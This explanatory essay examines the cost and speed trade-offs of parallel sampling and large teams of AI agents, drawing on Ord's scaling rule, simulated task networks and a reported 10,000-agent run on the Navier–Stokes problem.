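During RL, a correct answer earned a small bonus if the longest thread was short compared with the total text. The model averaged 71.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 72.2% for a version trained to reason serially. It was 1.22 times as fast on average, counting only the tokens that had to be generated in sequence. The speedup was 1.53 times on Minerva but only 1.03 times on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were harder to divide. In a timed test, four processors were 1.14 times as fast as one.

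Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, explains why the gains are small. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in order, then with k parallel threads

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

If s is 80%, four threads give a speed-up of 1.18, and no number of threads can give more than 1.25.

*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) reports a larger benefit. Its method succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 57.3% for serial search, when both took about five seconds. But Lian and colleagues note that this work used only synthetic data, and synthetic problems may be easier to divide than real ones.

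### Products that think in parallel

Google offers parallel thinking as Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) credits the mode's scores to exploring several hypotheses at once. The attempts may not be fully independent. Willison (2025) quotes a description of an earlier version in which the model revises and combines ideas as it goes.

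Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* gives the scores for a February 2026 upgrade. The table compares both releases with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose ARC-AGI-2 score comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* and whose other score comes from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the coloured-grid puzzles.

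| | Humanity's Last Exam | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.5% | 31.1% |
| Deep Think, December 2025 | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | 48.4% | 84.6% |

The differences reflect more than parallel thinking. The February release is a newer model, Gemini 3.1, and the December one could run code on ARC-AGI-2. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam also come from different testers, because Google took the Preview's score from Scale AI's leaderboard and measured Deep Think itself (*Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation*). The December gain of 3.5 points on that exam is probably the closest to a fair comparison.

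Google DeepMind (2026) also plots Deep Think's score on a test of olympiad-level proofs against inference compute on a logarithmic scale, and the score rises to as much as 90% with more compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro was likewise GPT-5 Thinking run with a parallel-compute setting.

### Short waits and large bills

Running attempts in parallel saves time but not tokens. The table assumes GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a 1,000-token question, 30,000 tokens per attempt and a speed of 100 tokens a second for each attempt. It leaves out the time and cost of choosing an answer.

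| Attempts | Cost | Wait if they run together | Wait if one chain wrote as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.21 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 8 | $9.66 | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 64 | $77 | 5 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| 1,000 | $1,208 | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |

In practice the wait grows slightly with the number of attempts, because the set isn't complete until the slowest one finishes. In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, Andrew Ng argues that falling token prices make parallel sampling a good bargain for products whose users don't want to wait.

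One attempt by a stronger model may be better value than several by a cheaper one. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by a cheap DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. By October 2026, Yang and colleagues had found the reverse in mathematics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with three attempts and a judge, solved 87% of the problems at 17.6 cents per problem, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% with one attempt at 10.3 cents. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, its three attempts would have cost slightly less than Opus's single attempt.

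### Which problems gain

Parallel sampling works best when the model succeeds occasionally and its successes are easy to verify, as they can be in a search for a counterexample. It adds little on problems the model nearly always solves, and it becomes too expensive when the chance of success per attempt is tiny. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a customer needs about 2.3 million attempts for a 90% chance of at least one correct answer.

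Long tasks whose steps depend on one another tend to have a very small p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins everything after it. A task of 50 steps succeeds in 7.7% of attempts, so 29 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. With 200 steps, the success rate falls to 0.0035%, and a 90% chance requires about 66,000 attempts. A model that could check each step and redo the wrong ones would finish in about 211 steps on average. Parallel attempts also don't shorten the task, because each one must work through all 200 steps in order.

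Sampling several attempts is also harder for agents, because they can make changes or send messages that a second attempt can't undo. Yang and colleagues therefore had models draft several plans, choose one and carry out only that one. On office-style tasks in simulated apps, this lowered the average success rate by more than 4 points. Much of the loss came from two models that often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparing plans would help an agent that could do it reliably.

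## Teams of agents working on one problem

In an agent team, several copies of a model work on one problem at the same time and exchange results, so later work can build on earlier work. When a model instead makes 100 independent attempts and one of them rules out an approach, the other 99 may still waste time on it. In September 2026, OpenAI used a team of about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A team can use a large token budget much faster than a single chain of thought, but it usually needs more tokens to make the same progress.

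### How a team works

In a typical team, several agents split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. Google's documentation page *Swarm (/swarm)* describes this arrangement, which is a feature of its Antigravity programming tool. In other teams, a coordinator assigns the parts.

Building on checked work makes a large difference on long tasks. The 200-step task, with each step right 95% of the time, needed about 66,000 independent attempts. A team could instead have three agents try each step and pass a correct version on to the next step, provided the team can recognise a correct version. If the agents' mistakes are independent, all three fail at a given step once in 8,000 times, so the team completes the task about 97.5% of the time with 600 single-step attempts.

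Agents can't read everything their teammates write. Ten agents that write 900,000 tokens each produce nine times as much text as fits in a context window of a million tokens, so they have to exchange summaries, which lose detail much as compaction does. The number of messages can also become unmanageable. If every agent wrote to every other, one round would take 90 messages for ten agents and about 100 million for 10,000. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a guide to building such teams, warns that communication doesn't automatically improve performance.

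### What ten agents are worth

In an autumn 2026 essay, *Swarm Scaling*, Ord treats teams as another form of inference scaling. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes the main result, that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each team member wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time.

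Ord generalises this with a rule in which a team of N agents is worth N^λ times the tokens of one of its members:

equivalent tokens for one agent = tokens per team member × N^λ

Dividing the work loses nothing if λ is 1, while extra agents add nothing if λ is 0. Economists use the same parameter for research by people, who can duplicate or obstruct each other's work, and call it "stepping on toes". Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that in standard economic models, doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress.

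Ord estimates that ten agents are worth 3 to 5 times as many tokens as one. Since 10^0.48 is 3 and 10^0.70 is 5, λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. The result for four agents fits the lower end, because 4^0.5 = 2.

| Agents | Worth, compared with one member | Total tokens, compared with an equally good single agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 to 2.6 times | 1.5 to 2.1 times |
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3.3 times |
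| 100 | 9 to 25 times | 4 to 11 times |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 times | 8 to 37 times |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 times | 16 to 123 times |

If λ is below 1, a team always does worse than a single agent using the same total number of tokens. At a λ of 0.5, four agents sharing a budget do as well as one agent with half that budget. On a log-x chart, a tenfold increase in agents adds 48–70% of the points gained from a tenfold increase in tokens in one chain. McFadyen and colleagues measured a gain of 11.7 points per tenfold increase on FrontierMath. At that rate, ten times as many agents would add 6 to 8 points.

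### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes this as the equations "blowing up". On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, OpenAI began running an unreleased model on all the open ones and a few other problems.

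According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could communicate with each other. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents and found the proof after 88 hours. In that time, it sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion output tokens.

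If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote 13 million tokens at an average of 41 a second. A single agent writing at that speed would need 100 years to produce as much text as the whole team. By Ord's rule, though, a team worth 81 to 625 times one of its members matches a single chain of about 1.1 to 8.1 billion tokens, which one agent could write in between ten months and six years.

The speed was expensive. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, which is consistent with the "millions of dollars" OpenAI executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At the same price, the output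 of the equivalent single chain would cost about $50,000 to $400,000.

These comparisons extrapolate Ord's rule far beyond the result that Clark quotes, which is for four agents. OpenAI's team was 2,500 times larger. If teams followed the rule up to 100 agents and gained nothing after that, the 10,000 would be worth only 9 to 25 times one agent. The single chain is also hypothetical. It would fill a million-token context window more than 1,000 times, and compaction might have ruined it long before the end.

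Each agent sent an average of one message every 20 minutes, and the team wrote 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so the agents probably didn't share most of their reasoning. They also can't all have messaged one another, because 2.7 million messages is less than 3% of the number needed for each agent to message every other agent once.

OpenAI has not published a comparison with a smaller team or a single agent, so readers can't tell from this run how much the team contributed. The model itself was also, in OpenAI's words, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says its agents did not see that work, but that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products could have helped improve its models, though it considers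 this unlikely.

### Steps that have to wait

A single exponent also doesn't account for the structure of the task. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. In the standard team, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an agent runs out of ready steps. Chai scores each run by the share of steps completed and by the best result found. The networks resemble two real searches by AI agents, one for a better way to train a language model and one for a better way to train an image generator.

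A typical network has 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step builds on at least one step in the layer above, and steps take longer in later layers, from 1 unit of time in the first to 10 in the last. One agent would need roughly 3,000 units to complete every step. A chain of steps from the first layer to the last takes about 94 units, however many agents there are. So even with perfect coordination, a team could finish at most about 32 times as fast as one agent.

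Ord's rule would make 10,000 agents at least 81 times as effective as one. That exceeds the limit of 32 for a task of this shape, so the rule can't hold at that size. With a λ of 0.7, it would reach the limit at about 140 agents. Other tasks may divide much further, such as a search through a million possible counterexamples, where almost no steps depend on one another. In a long calculation, nearly every step may depend on others.

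Most of the best results in Chai's networks are also near the end of a chain, about 94% of the way down in networks of this size. Near the start, five out of six new steps improve on the step they build from, but in the last layer only one in three does. More agents can try more variations at each stage, but they can't reach the late improvements without going through the earlier stages.

The simulations also suggest a reason to run several separate teams. Chai lets independent attempts at a task start in different directions, some more promising than others, and only about one network in six contains a result that scores at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 is excellent. A single large team exploring one network can do no better than the best result in it. Six smaller teams exploring different networks have about a two-in-three chance that at least one network contains such a result, although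 each team has fewer agents to find it.

### Faster answers or harder problems

Shortly after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Patel (2026) interviewed Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create o1 and now works on agent teams. Brown said that longer thinking keeps improving results until the wait becomes impractical, since nobody wants to wait three years for a response. He said a team of agents gets around that limit, but less efficiently, because no single agent has all the context. Patel was surprised that the loss of efficiency from working in parallel wasn't larger. Brown replied that there is not yet very good science on teams of this size.

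If Ord's rule is right, a team of 10,000 agents uses 16 to 123 times as many tokens as an equally good single agent. This large penalty is less noticeable than it might be because the single agent would take years.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He accepts that teams solve many problems faster, but argues that their ability to solve harder problems often grows more slowly as agents are added, and may level off. He contrasts the experimental results with forecasts in which millions of AI researchers working in parallel set off an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

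Naam cites a figure from OpenAI's own research, where token use per researcher increased 124-fold but the number of experiments increased only 1.6-fold. In the form of Ord's rule, that is an exponent of about 0.1, far below 0.5 to 0.7. This is weak evidence about teams of agents, because experiments also need processors and people's attention, which may have been in short supply, and researchers could have used the extra tokens to design better experiments instead of running more.

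Ord had hoped that λ would be lower, because a low value would make an intelligence explosion less likely. His estimate can be reconciled with Naam's scepticism, because Ord measures a team's value in tokens, and scores usually rise only with the logarithm of tokens. By his estimate, 10,000 times as many agents are equivalent to 81 to 625 times as many tokens, which would add 22 to 33 points at 11.7 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. That is a modest gain for so many agents, but it would be enough to solve some problems that a single agent could not.

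I think Naam separates speed from difficulty too sharply. A problem that would take one agent six years is impractical to solve for most purposes, so a team that solves it in four days makes a new result available. But Naam is right that a team helps only if the model can make progress on the problem at all. If every agent lacks the same key idea, 10,000 of them may try the same failed approaches.

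Better coordination could also raise the return. In *Import AI*, Clark suggests that agents could bring greater gains than those seen so far if they learn to work together productively. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes an experiment at the programming company Cursor that compared an older and a newer team design on building SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The newer design coordinated its agents better and delivered similar quality at a fraction of the cost. λ therefore depends partly on the software that runs the team, and an estimate from autumn 2026 may soon be out of date.

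### Comparing teams and single agents at equal cost

A fair comparison would give one agent and a team the same amount of money for the same problems, but the results companies advertise usually don't meet that standard. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* cites figures for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the model scored 78.4% as a team and 60.6% as a single agent, and the team was up to 4.5 times as fast. Some of the 18-point gain may come from a larger total token budget rather than from teamwork.

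Doubleword, which sells computing services for AI models, also compared a team with a single agent on a security audit of its own software. The code had 512 files and about 2.4 million tokens, too much for one context window. The company concluded that a team can beat a single agent on both cost and output when the work is broad and easy to divide.

This seems to contradict Ord's rule, but a customer also pays for the text that agents reread. Suppose one agent reads the 512 files one at a time at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, rereading its context at every step and clearing it after each third of the files. It would reread about 205 million tokens, for $82. If 32 agents read 16 files each, they would reread only about 19 million in total, for less than $8. Reading the files the first time would cost $19 either way, so the input would cost $101 for the single agent and $27 for the team. The team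 could therefore write twice as much output as the single agent and still cost less.

The saving would be smaller if the agents needed to read each other's files. A security flaw that involves several parts of a program may be visible only to an agent that has seen all of them.

### When to use a team instead of a longer chain

The clearest reason to use a team of agents is to meet a deadline. By Ord's rule, finishing k times as fast takes k^(1/λ) agents, each writing 1/k as many tokens as a single agent would. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, finishing ten times as fast takes 27 to 100 agents and 2.7 to 10 times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens might be worthwhile for a hospital that needs an answer tonight, but probably not for a mathematician with a year to spare.

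For smaller speed-ups, faster generation is an alternative to a team. To match the 2.5-fold speed-up of Anthropic's fast mode, a team would need four to six agents and 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. It would cost about as much as fast mode, which doubles the price. Fast mode is simpler and works even when the steps depend on one another, but it can't achieve the 100-fold speed-up that a team sometimes can.

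A team can also be better when a single chain would outgrow its context window. Ord suggests that adding agents may become competitive if compaction makes further thinking much less effective. In Tillman's terms, suppose that extra tokens beyond one full window raise the score at half the earlier rate. A chain ten windows long would then be equivalent to about 3.2 windows (10^0.5) at the earlier rate. By Ord's rule, ten agents that each fill one window would be equivalent to 3 to 5 windows, using the same number of tokens in a tenth of the time.

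In general, a team outperforms a single chain at equal tokens when λ is higher than the fraction of the earlier slope that survives compaction. A single chain would therefore probably do better on coding tasks, where compaction did newer models little harm. A team has a better chance on web searches, where compaction does more damage. Team members also lose information by relying on summaries of each other's work, but Ord points out that his measurements already include that loss.

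Very large efforts will probably need both methods. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work was shared among 10,000 agents, and each still used 13 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window at least a dozen times.
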